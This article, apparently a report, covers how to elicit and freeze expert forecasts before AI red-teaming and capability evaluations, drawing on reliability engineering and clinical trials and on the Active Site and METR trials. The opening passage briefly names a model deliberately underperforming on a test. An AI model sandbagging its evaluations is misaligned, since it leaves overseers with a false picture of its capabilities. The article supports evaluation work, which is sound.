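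The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and it overstates the evidence if they are not. Suppose the model tried only ten plans, with 20 small variations of each, and all the variations of a plan work or fail together. The test then contains only ten independent attempts, and the probability of absence again rises only to 55%. All 200 attempts may also share a flaw, such as a badly configured tool or a model that is deliberately underperforming, and running more attempts with the same flaw would not help. If the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the test would have missed a real capability altogether, her final probability of absence should be 74% instead of 84%.

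### Conservative Bayesian inference

An analyst who fits Beta(1, 49) to two answers assumes a great deal that the expert never said. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed for safety software, uses only what the expert said and assumes the worst about the rest.

The founding paper by Bishop and colleagues grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original plan required that the reactor's main protection software fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the argument seemed to be that because people were reasonably confident in the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted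 to know when that reasoning is valid.

One method needs as little as one statement from an expert. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from an unsafe state is below 0.001. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) adds that such statements should rest on evidence obtained before operational testing.

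In general, the expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y. Many priors agree with this, and the worst puts all her confidence at exactly y and all her doubt at 100%. The chance of failure on the next attempt is then at most

x + y − xy.

To get this bound down to one in 1,000, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the failure probability is below one in 10,000, so the Sizewell reasoning holds only if she has almost no doubt.

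A run without failures makes the bound more useful because it rules out the highest failure rates.

| What the analyst uses | Chance of failure on the next attempt, before the test | After 200 attempts without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 49) | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Only her 95th percentile | At most 10.6% | At most 5.9% |
| Her median and 95th percentile | At most 8.4% | At most 1.5% |

With only the 95th percentile, the bound can never fall below 5.9%, however long the run, because the worst prior places 95% of her belief at exactly 5.9% and leaves no lower rate for the evidence to support. Adding her median allows the bound to fall much further. The gap between 1.5% and 0.4% is then the reassurance that comes from the shape of the beta curve.

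An expert can also assign some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, but the method still gives cautious results. In one of Bishop and colleagues' cases, an expert is 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 0.0005, and that 90% includes a 50% chance that the system has no faults. After 500 demands without a failure, the chance of no faults rises only to 60.5%. A system that fails on 0.05% of demands would have about a 78% chance of passing the same test, so passing is weak evidence that a system has no faults.

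Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* how much more testing this caution can require. They consider an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a flat prior, she needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If she keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, she needs 46,861.

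The method has a more serious limitation for red-teaming, where some attempts usually succeed. Salako and Muhammad show that once the system has failed, the bound is useless unless the expert has given probabilities for at least three ranges of the failure rate. If she has given only her 95th percentile, the worst prior puts 95% of her belief at a failure rate of exactly zero. One failure rules out that rate and leaves only the other 5% of her belief, which may be at a rate close to 100%. They also note earlier work which found that small departures from independence could change the results considerably.

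Conservative inference is therefore most useful as a check on the fitted curve. If the developer would make the same decision under Beta(1, 49) and under the bound, nobody needs to argue about the shape of the prior. If not, the organiser knows which extra question to ask the expert. The organiser should never record the worst-case prior as the expert's forecast, because she does not believe it and it may not be the worst case for a different question.

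### Linking a test result to harm

The expert can also say in advance how likely a real-world event would be after each possible evaluation result. Suppose the organiser asks for the probability that, within a year of the model's release, police somewhere will publicly link its answers to a serious crime. The organiser takes the probability of each result from the expert's prior predictive distribution, and the expert supplies the probability of the event given each result.

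| Successes in 200 attempts | Probability of the result | Probability of harm given the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 48.3% | 1% |
| 3 to 9 | 41.0% | 3% |
| 10 or more | 10.7% | 12% |

Her conditional forecasts must average back to her unconditional forecast, with each one weighted by the probability of its result:

0.483 × 1% + 0.410 × 3% + 0.107 × 12% ≈ 3.0%.

If she had earlier given 6% for the same harm, at least one of her answers has to change. She may have set the probability of harm after bad results too low, she may think bad results are more likely than her curve implies, or the 6% may have been a careless guess. If she had given 0.5%, changing the probabilities of the results could not make her answers consistent, because 0.5% is lower than all three conditional forecasts.

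The same rule applies to her estimate of θ. After k successes in 200 attempts, her mean estimate should be (1 + k)/250. She expects four successes on average, and (1 + 4)/250 is 2%, the same as her mean estimate now. An expert who is sure that any test result would lower her estimate should lower it before the test.

The check works only if every forecast makes the same assumption about what the company does with the model. A company that sees ten successes may strengthen the safeguards or cancel the release, so harm could be less likely after an alarming result than after a mildly worrying one. If the organiser wants to know what the result shows about the model, all the forecasts, including the unconditional one, should assume that the company releases the model unchanged.

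Experts can learn to be more consistent. In *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, Ouyang, Eng and colleagues worked with ten clinicians who had not seen the outcomes of a trial of walking exercises after a stroke. The researchers wanted to know how far the results of usual care had changed over a year. Each clinician gave a best guess for 16 scenarios, one with no data and 15 with hypothetical results from samples of 10, 30 or 100 patients. To be consistent, an answer should lie between the clinician's guess without data and the hypothetical result, and closer to the result when the sample is larger. For each clinician, the researchers found the prior that best explained all 16 answers and pointed out where the answers conflicted.

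Seven clinicians revised their answers. Consistency was measured by the typical gap between a clinician's answers and those implied by the best-fitting prior. Five of the seven started with a gap of more than 6 metres, and four of those five brought it within 4 metres. Most of the underlying priors changed only modestly, which suggests that the clinicians were correcting slips more than changing their minds. But some felt pressure to revise, and a consistent belief can still be unreasonable. The most consistent clinician was almost certain that nothing had changed, and Ouyang and colleagues questioned whether anyone could justify so much certainty.

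### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues elicited links of this kind in a two-hour online workshop. They used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, for which the fastest human team's recorded solving times ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They started from professional forecasters' baseline estimate of 25% without AI. The experts wrote down their own estimates, discussed them in two groups, and then revised them.

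The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% for the models of the time and at 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between the two groups of experts. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest team 42 minutes, the four members of one group gave final estimates between 35% and 45%, while the three members of the other gave 27% or 28%. The first group thought many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought real malware work is much messier than isolated puzzles, and few criminals know how to use a model well.

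This was a disagreement about what the test means for the world, and a more precise Cybench score would not settle it. The workshop's design may also have affected the estimates, because the experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty and some felt a pull to raise their estimate each time. These answers alone are not enough to run the averaging check. The 25% baseline describes criminals without AI, so it is not an average over models of different ability. The organisers would also have needed each expert's probabilities for how capable the next model would be, and an overall forecast for that model.

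SaferAI's fuller method does this for every step of an attack, at about five levels of AI capability. A computer then draws values from the experts' fitted curves thousands of times and combines them into an overall risk. Each draw uses values from a single expert, so one person's optimism about the first step is not combined with another's pessimism about the second. Multiplying probabilities can make shared errors grow quickly. If an expert overestimates each of five probabilities by a fifth, their product is about two and a half times the correct value.

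*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports one test of whether experts can spot bad numbers. The team falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities and sent all 12, with reasons, to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three false ones. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and planted errors. The full procedure can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. If testers fail to draw out a model's full capability, every estimate that relies on their scores will be too low. The team hopes to register predictions for future uplift trials in cybersecurity, whose results could show whether the links it has elicited are accurate.

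## Collecting forecasts while the results are still hidden

A forecast is worth little if a panel member had already heard the result or if somebody could have edited the answers afterwards, even if the question was well written and the curve carefully fitted. Medical statisticians have worked on these problems since at least the early 1990s because they often need experts' priors for trials of new treatments. Most of their methods would also work for AI evaluations.

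### The MYPAN meeting

The MYPAN trial compares two drugs for polyarteritis nodosa, a disease of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, estimated that a conventional trial would need 513 patients on each drug and take well over 30 years to recruit them. They expected to recruit only 40 patients in total, so the trial's conclusions would depend heavily on the prior.

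Fifteen specialists met for two days. They heard a summary of the published evidence, practised on a simple example, answered a questionnaire alone, and went through their answers one by one with a statistician. They then discussed their differences as a group that day and agreed on a shared prior the next morning. They put the most likely rate of remission at 70% for cyclophosphamide, the older drug (90% range: 30% to 91%), and at 65% for the newer one.

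The organisers had withheld the unpublished results of MYCYC, a trial of the same two drugs in a related disease. Once the group had agreed its prior, they described how MYCYC worked and asked how relevant its results would be to MYPAN. They then revealed that 74% of MYCYC patients on cyclophosphamide and 73% on the newer drug had gone into remission. Adding these results moved the panel's most likely remission rates to 74% and 71%. The 70 MYCYC patients on cyclophosphamide raised the weight of the prior for that drug from 5 patients to 17, so each counted for about a sixth of a MYPAN patient.

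The panel's first prior was prospective for MYPAN, which had not begun, and outcome-blinded for MYCYC, which had finished. Asking the specialists about MYCYC's relevance before showing them its results made it harder for anyone to dismiss the trial because they disliked what it found. An AI panel could likewise decide how much red-team results for an older model should count before seeing them. Hampson and colleagues let the specialists revise their views on relevance after seeing the results. An organiser who allows this should keep both sets of answers, since hindsight could have affected the later set.

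### Choosing and preparing the panel

In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) recommend 10 to 20 experts, split over several sessions if their schedules conflict. They warn that long experience and many publications do not reliably predict accuracy, and *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* adds that choosing people by such credentials tends to make panels too alike. For a red-teaming forecast, an organiser might combine people who attack models, people who build safeguards, a statistician and a few superforecasters. Volunteers may hold stronger views than people who decline. Inviting people at random from a list of those eligible reduces this bias, and recording why people decline helps to detect it.

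Organisers disagree about whether to include forecasters who have a stake in the outcome. Lan, Plint and colleagues (2022), in *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution*, excluded doctors who were leading their trial at individual hospitals. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017), in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, describe more than 30 elicitations at the drug company GSK. These often used members of the project team because they knew the most. GSK recorded their conflicts of interest and tried to include some independent experts. Outsiders are the better choice for a forecast that has to convince the public, and the AI developer's staff can make a separate forecast.

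Each member should also declare what she already knows. The organiser should ask "What have you seen or heard about tests of this model?" rather than "Have you seen the results?", because someone who has only heard a colleague sound relieved could truthfully answer no to the second question. The organiser should ask again just before closing the forecasts. The facilitator, who leads the discussion, should not know the results either, since a facial expression could reveal them.

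Every expert then gets the same evidence file. Without a shared file, two experts may disagree only because they have read different system cards. Lan and colleagues sent theirs a week ahead. For the 200 attempts, the file should describe the attacker and the grading and give the results of comparable attacks on earlier models, including unfavorable results. The analyst can also use the file to see which data the priors already contain.

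Experts next answer practice questions. At the MYPAN meeting, the specialists glimpsed a jar of 60 pink and black blocks, then estimated the most likely share of pink blocks and a share they were 75% sure the true one exceeded. Volunteers then drew blocks from a bag, five at a time, while a screen showed how the draws changed the group's beliefs. GSK learned that training matters when it asked experts for quartiles. Some gave answers that produced U-shaped curves unrelated to what they believed, and others thought their curve had to be a symmetrical bell. GSK came to prefer having experts build a histogram out of chips.

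Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for the elicitation, so anyone organising forecasts about an AI model has to start recruiting and training the panel before the model exists.

### Private estimates and discussion

Members first answer alone. Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), they give, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Lan and colleagues also asked for the best estimate after the two limits, because people who give it first tend to set limits too close to it. The wording of a question can also influence answers. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, avoided asking for the chance that a rate lay between two stated numbers,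 in case the numbers suggested an answer.

After fitting a curve, the analyst can tell each expert how much data her forecast is equivalent to. For Beta(1, 49), that is about 50 attempts. The MYPAN specialists became less certain about the difference between the drugs when they saw this kind of figure, but the prior they agreed on before seeing MYCYC's results was still equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug, nearly twice as many as the trial expected to recruit. Jiang and colleagues suggest that experts adjust their answers so that the prior does not overwhelm the data. That may suit the analysis of a trial, but a forecaster who widens her range for this reason is no longer stating what she believes. A facilitator should ask her whether she knows as much as 50 attempts would have taught her, and accept the answer.

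The analyst then shows the group everyone's ranges without names, and the facilitator asks why they differ. Jiang and colleagues found that 15 minutes was usually enough to discuss two quantities. Sometimes the ranges differ because the experts have been answering different questions. In one GSK session, the experts split into three camps over how well patients would respond to standard treatment. Some were picturing patients who had never had that treatment, and others were picturing patients for whom it had already failed. The group reached agreement once the facilitator explained that the trial concerned the more severe cases.

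Other disagreements are real. In another GSK session, a doctor predicted that colleagues eager to enrol patients would temporarily reduce the patients' medication so that they had enough flare-ups to qualify. Restoring the medication before the trial would make those patients look unusually healthy during it. A second doctor expected investigators to follow the intended rules. GSK kept two priors, one for each possibility, and tightened the entry criteria. An AI panel might disagree about whether the developer will patch a safeguard halfway through the test, and the organiser could forbid this or collect a forecast for each case.

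After the discussion, members answer alone again, and these second answers are their final forecasts. The organiser should also keep the first answers. If one member later admits to having known the result, she may have influenced everyone during the discussion, but the others' first answers are still usable.

### Combining the forecasts

Four established protocols differ mainly in how experts interact and how their answers become one forecast.

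| Protocol | Contact between experts | Group forecast | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | Discussion after private estimates | Experts agree on what a rational, independent observer would believe | The group can weigh people's reasons | Forceful members may dominate |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Analyst averages the final private answers | Works by video and keeps individual forecasts | An average can hide a real disagreement |
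| Delphi | Summaries of the group's answers over several rounds, often anonymous | Analyst combines the last answers | Less deference to senior people | Fewer chances to notice a misread question |
| Cooke's method | None needed for the estimates | Analyst gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions | Rewards demonstrated accuracy | Needs suitable test questions |

SHELF suits a company that needs one prior and wants its staff to debate the evidence. Hampson and colleagues chose a similar approach for MYPAN because the specialists had different experience and a formula could not easily weight their opinions. But *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a systematic review, lists dominant voices, groupthink and deference to rank among the known risks of in-person panels. A consensus also can't show which members were accurate.

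Cooke's method needs questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, a facilitator wrote such questions about past changes in food prices, and the forecasts gave the most weight to the experts whose answers were most accurate and informative. Jiang and colleagues think suitable questions would be hard to find for rare diseases. AI evaluators could use unpublished scores of older models, but they would need many of them. With only ten questions, the weights would partly reflect luck, because an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten would be right on all ten 35% of the time, and an overconfident expert whose ranges contain it only eight times in ten would still do so 11% of the time.

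IDEA is probably the best default for AI evaluations because it works remotely and produces individual forecasts that can be scored. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has helped groups predict which research findings would replicate, which is similar to forecasting the result of a safety test. However, the paper was written by people who developed the protocol.

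The analyst still has to choose how to average the experts' forecasts. One expert might hold Beta(1, 49), with 90% of her belief between 0.1% and 5.9%, while another holds Beta(20, 80), with 90% of his between 13.8% and 26.9%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 7.0% to 16.4%, which both experts think unlikely. Averaging the curves keeps a peak for each expert and gives only an 11% chance that the rate lies in that middle range. Jiang and colleagues call the evidence mixed, but note that averaging curves may work better. Dallow and colleagues prefer to report separate priors when experts strongly disagree, since an average may represent nobody's view. Publishing the individual curves beside the average lets readers choose which to use.

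### Freezing the forecasts

An organiser should register the plan as well as the forecasts. Jiang and colleagues advise uploading the protocol to ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework, a public archive of research plans, before the first session. For an AI safety evaluation, the plan should give the questions, the rules for joining the panel, and the methods for averaging and scoring the forecasts. Otherwise, the analyst could try several averages after the test and report the one closest to the result.

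The organiser freezes the forecasts by saving them in a single file, giving a copy to somebody outside the company and publishing the file's hash with a time stamp. The red team starts only after that person confirms receipt. If the test has already run, the evaluator should first lock the results in the same way, and the company should keep panel members out of any folder or dashboard that shows the results. A log of who opened those files is better evidence that nobody on the panel looked than a promise from the panel members.

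The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives elicitation a modest role in its draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026). It writes that a formal exercise "may be helpful" in deciding how much weight to give earlier data, and that companies should consult the agency first and specify their method in advance. The draft does not ask companies to put an elicitation plan in a public registry, although Jiang and colleagues describe the FDA's advice as a recommendation to pre-register.

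The FDA also sees advantages in settling how to use earlier trials before learning their results, as the MYPAN panel did. It wants companies to list the sources they rejected as well as those they used, show that they did not pick only favourable evidence, and plan for results that conflict with the prior. The guidance is not binding. A Federal Register notice (2026) asked for comments by 13 March so that the FDA would be sure to consider them before it began work on the final version.

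### How the process fails

Results can leak before publication. In *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* (2012), Hemming, Chilton and colleagues describe inviting 34 experts to forecast the effect of a scheme to reduce prescribing errors. Fifteen took part. Two others declined because they had already seen the results, which had not yet appeared in a journal or at a conference. Less scrupulous experts might have taken part without disclosing that they had seen them.

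A leak may show up as forecasts that are both narrow and accurate, especially from somebody with a poor record on other questions. It is also suspicious if a panel's 90% ranges always contain the result. If the ranges are well calibrated, the chance of this happening on 50 unrelated questions is about 0.5%. Ranges that are much too wide would produce the same record, so the analyst has to check their width before concluding that there was a leak.

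Even when results are hidden, experts may also state their hopes as beliefs. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Brownstein, Louis and colleagues, 2019) describes the TOXO trial of a drug meant to protect people with HIV from a brain infection. While the trial was running, researchers questioned five experts who had only the information available before it began. All five expected the drug to help, and two were almost certain of a large benefit. The drug did not clearly prevent the infection, and more people died in the group taking it. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial in December 1991.

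Brownstein and colleagues reran the monitoring afterwards with the experts' priors. Each of the five priors, and their average, would have given a later warning of harm than a flat prior. A panel that badly wants a safeguard to work could delay an alarm about an AI model in the same way. Signs of wishful thinking include forecasts that all lean the way the members would like, and reasoning based on what a safeguard is meant to do rather than on how similar ones have performed. Dallow and colleagues have facilitators challenge such reasoning and show experts how often drugs at the same stage succeed. For some drugs, they ask separately for the chance that the drug has no effect. A facilitator for an AI safety evaluation could likewise ask for the chance that the red team finds a complete bypass, and then for the safeguard's failure rate if it doesn't.

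Figures in the evidence file can influence experts' forecasts. Hemming and colleagues told their panel that PINCER was designed to detect a 50% fall in errors at medical practices using the scheme and a 10% fall at the others. For three quite different kinds of error, the panel's average guesses were falls of 40%, 37% and 43% at practices using the scheme, and 17%, 20% and 20% at the others. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that the design figures may have anchored these guesses, but they were not worried by the answers. Anchoring would produce such similar guesses, but the experts may simply have had no reason to expect different effects for different kinds of error. An organiser can test for anchoring by leaving such figures out of the file for a randomly chosen half of the panel and comparing the two halves' answers.

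Hemming and colleagues also kept their panel unaware of the trial's results, then wrote that "with hindsight this might not have been necessary". They cite a source for this but give no argument. The trial had so many patients that the priors hardly affected its conclusions, but Hemming and colleagues also say that the similarity between the experts' opinions and the data adds confidence in the findings. That would not follow if the experts had seen the data, so blinding was necessary for at least this claim.

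Forecasters may want to revise their answers after a hint about the results, even if nothing has leaked. For example, if a company postpones its launch the day after the red team starts, an alert forecaster will raise her estimate. She may be right to do so, but the new estimate is a separate forecast based on partial news of the result. The organiser should record it with its own time and reason, and leave the frozen forecast unchanged. If the file's version history shows a cluster of edits just after such an event and nobody has logged a reason, the organiser should not treat the edited answers as blind.

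Finally, a developer can publish only the forecasts that make it look good. A hash alone does not prevent this, because the developer could deposit 21 sealed forecasts, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 20, and later open only the one that came true. The registry should therefore number every forecast and publish the total in advance, so that anyone can see how many remain unopened.

### A specimen record for the 200 attempts

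The imaginary record below has only five panel members so that it fits on a page. Their final priors all appeared in earlier examples. The average of the five curves gives a 7% chance that the red team never succeeds, a 70% chance of 1 to 19 successes and a 23% chance of 20 or more. Most of that 23% comes from member E, which readers can see only because the record lists each forecast.

Forecasters answer one question: in what share of 200 attempts will the red team obtain an answer that the safeguards should block? The average gives each final curve equal weight. Times are in UTC.

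| When | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Organiser registers the question and plan | Developer's safety lead knows the score of a February snapshot; the organiser does not |
| 4 March | Six candidates declare interests and exposure | F has seen the February score and leaves the panel |
| 5 March | Organiser sends the evidence file | Panel knows results for three older models and none for this one |
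| 12 March, 14:00 | Practice, then first private estimates | Members see only their own answers |
| 12 March, 15:00 | Discussion, then final private estimates | Members see the first answers without names; the facilitator knows no results |
| 12 March, 17:00 | Members confirm their declarations; organiser freezes the file and publishes its hash | Organiser, analyst and outside evaluator hold the forecasts; developer, red team and graders do not |
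| 13 March, 09:00 | Red team starts, after the evaluator confirms receipt | Red team begins to learn the results |
| 16 March | C reads that the launch has slipped and asks to raise her forecast | Organiser logs the request as late and keeps the frozen forecast |
| 20 March | Graders lock the results | Red team, graders and developer know them; the panel does not |
| 23 March | Evaluator publishes the forecasts and results together | Everyone |

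| Member | Interests and exposure | First average guess | Final prior | Final average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, security researcher | None | 1% | Beta(1, 49) | 2.0% |
| B, superforecaster | None | 3% | Beta(2, 78) | 2.5% |
| C, safeguards engineer | Works for a competitor | 5% | Beta(1, 19) | 5.0% |
| D, statistician | None | 6% | Beta(10, 190) | 5.0% |
| E, former red-teamer | Attacked the developer's previous model | 20% | Beta(30, 170) | 15.0% |
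| Panel | | 7.0% | Average of the five curves | 5.9% |

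## What AI safety experts predicted before results came in

Few real evaluations have a forecasting record as complete as the hypothetical one above. The closest is probably the survey attached to Active Site's laboratory trial. Forecasters in the survey predicted both the trial's result and what it would imply about the risk of an epidemic.

### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR essay (2026) by a co-author of the trial. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do the laboratory work.

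*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Active Site recruited 153 novices around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

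Four people with language models and five without completed all three tasks, which gives the ratio of 0.79 mentioned earlier. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The models may have helped with parts of the work, such as cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's five tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

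Before the trial, the team assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Researchers need figures like these to decide how many people to recruit, so a trial's planning documents often contain an implicit forecast. The 40.4% rate implied about 31 successes in the group with models, but there were four. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

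### What 77 forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were available. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
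| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Chance could explain the forecasting error for the internet-only group, because a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 participants about 9% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the error for the other group, since the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 participants is about one in a million at a true rate of 27%, and about 0.3% even at the superforecasters' 16%. These calculations treat each median forecast as certain, and a forecaster who gave a wide range might have allowed for such a low result.

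It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated how much the models would multiply success. Dividing the overall medians gives a predicted ratio of 27/12, or 2.25, which lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The predicted gap of 15 percentage points does not fit the data, because a rough 95% interval for the true gap runs from −9 to +6 points. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of only 1.33, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the three core tasks from their pooled analysis. Their large errors came mainly from thinking that beginners would cope much better in a laboratory than they did. (Dividing one group median by another is crude, since the two may come from different people.)

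The evidence that superforecasters did better than experts is weak. Parry and colleagues ran four comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant. The closest to significance (p = 0.065) compared virologists with everyone else on their forecasts for the trial group that had models. The researchers also used a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the same 77 forecasters to see how much the results varied. Superforecasters gave the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples, so the order may have been different in up to a quarter of them. Neither method accounts for everyone having predicted the same trial. If a different set of beginners had done much better, the virologists might have been the most accurate.

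The team also lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used models. Forecasters who had the original threshold in mind therefore overestimated by even more than the table shows.

The virologists' forecast of 40%, recorded before the results were out, is good evidence that biologists did not already know what the result would be. The result is easy to explain afterwards, because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A biologist who read this in 2026 might well feel that she had known it all along.

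### Whether the result changed their view of the risk

The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. When 65 of them answered again knowing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

The institute had also collected conditional forecasts. The median forecast of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks, and 1.3% if half did. It was 0.7% if, in a 2026 repeat of the trial, 25% of people with models and 5% of those without succeeded.

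The actual success rate was almost exactly 5%. The median forecast conditional on that rate was 0.3%, which roughly agrees with the later median of 0.2%. This is a weak check on whether forecasters updated as they said they would, because Parry and colleagues compare medians and don't report individual changes. The medians could agree even if many individuals departed from their conditional forecasts in opposite directions. At least some of the questions also set conditions about newer models, and respondents saw each other's forecasts before the second survey, which may explain some of the change. A proper test would compare each forecaster's conditional estimate for a 5% success rate with her revised estimate before she saw anyone else's.

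Most forecasters had expected too many successes, and in every group the conditional estimates rose with the success rate. By the averaging rule described earlier, anyone for whom both were true should have lowered her estimate at least slightly. Some of the 30 people who didn't change their estimates may have considered the trial irrelevant to epidemics, or seen no point in changing 0.3% to 0.28%. Others may have been anchored to their first answer. The published counts aren't detailed enough to distinguish these explanations.

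Forecasters changed their minds far more about laboratory skills. After seeing the result, their median forecast for the group with models was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. A forecaster who had expected 27%, about as confidently as if she had already watched ten participants, and then saw 4 of 77 succeed should expect (2.7 + 4)/(10 + 77), or 7.7%, from another trial of the same models. A forecast of 7% for models a year newer therefore allows for little improvement in the models.

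There are reasons to expect some progress. Companies launched four frontier models while the trial was running, according to the essay for METR. The essay also suggests that such trials may understate what a model can do, because many people are slow to learn how to use it and outside developers need months to build tools around it. For example, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

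The participants who best predicted the trial did not have a very different view of the danger. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions and identified the 15 best forecasters, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. Both figures are lower than the whole sample's, but estimates within each group ranged so widely that the difference means little.

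### The biorisk study and the virology test

Before the Active Site survey, the institute had surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about AI and epidemics. In its best-known result, described earlier, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That was one of 13 conditions. In another, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median for that condition was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that AI companies had protected their models against jailbreaks and that the law required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The generalists' answers were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

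The respondents also predicted when AI would meet each condition. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists until after 2030. o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

The experts' 1.5% estimate was conditional on a test in the first quarter of 2026 showing that AI matched the virologists, which o3 had already done. The institute didn't publish a second round with the same people, but the Active Site survey, conducted after o3 passed the test, offers a rough comparison. Its median was 0.3%, a fifth of the earlier panel's estimate. The later survey's question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything.

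The two panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. The second panel may have worried less from the start, or some of its members may not have heard about o3. Experts may also have thought it would be alarming for a model to pass the virology test, then decided after one passed that the test hadn't measured much. Conditional forecasts are meant to expose this kind of reinterpretation, but they can do so only if an organiser goes back to the people who made them.

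Together, the two surveys suggest that experts misjudged how closely test scores and practical help were related. In one, they expected models to take years to match virologists at answering questions. In the other, they expected people using such models to succeed in the laboratory about five times as often as they actually did. Someone who knew only that experts had underestimated the test score might have raised every forecast about AI and biology to compensate, which would have made the laboratory forecast worse.

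### METR's developer trial

Experts also overestimated how much AI would help programmers. METR studies this because a company whose engineers work much faster may develop more powerful models sooner. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

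| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured result had a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small, but a time saving of a third or more is far outside that interval.

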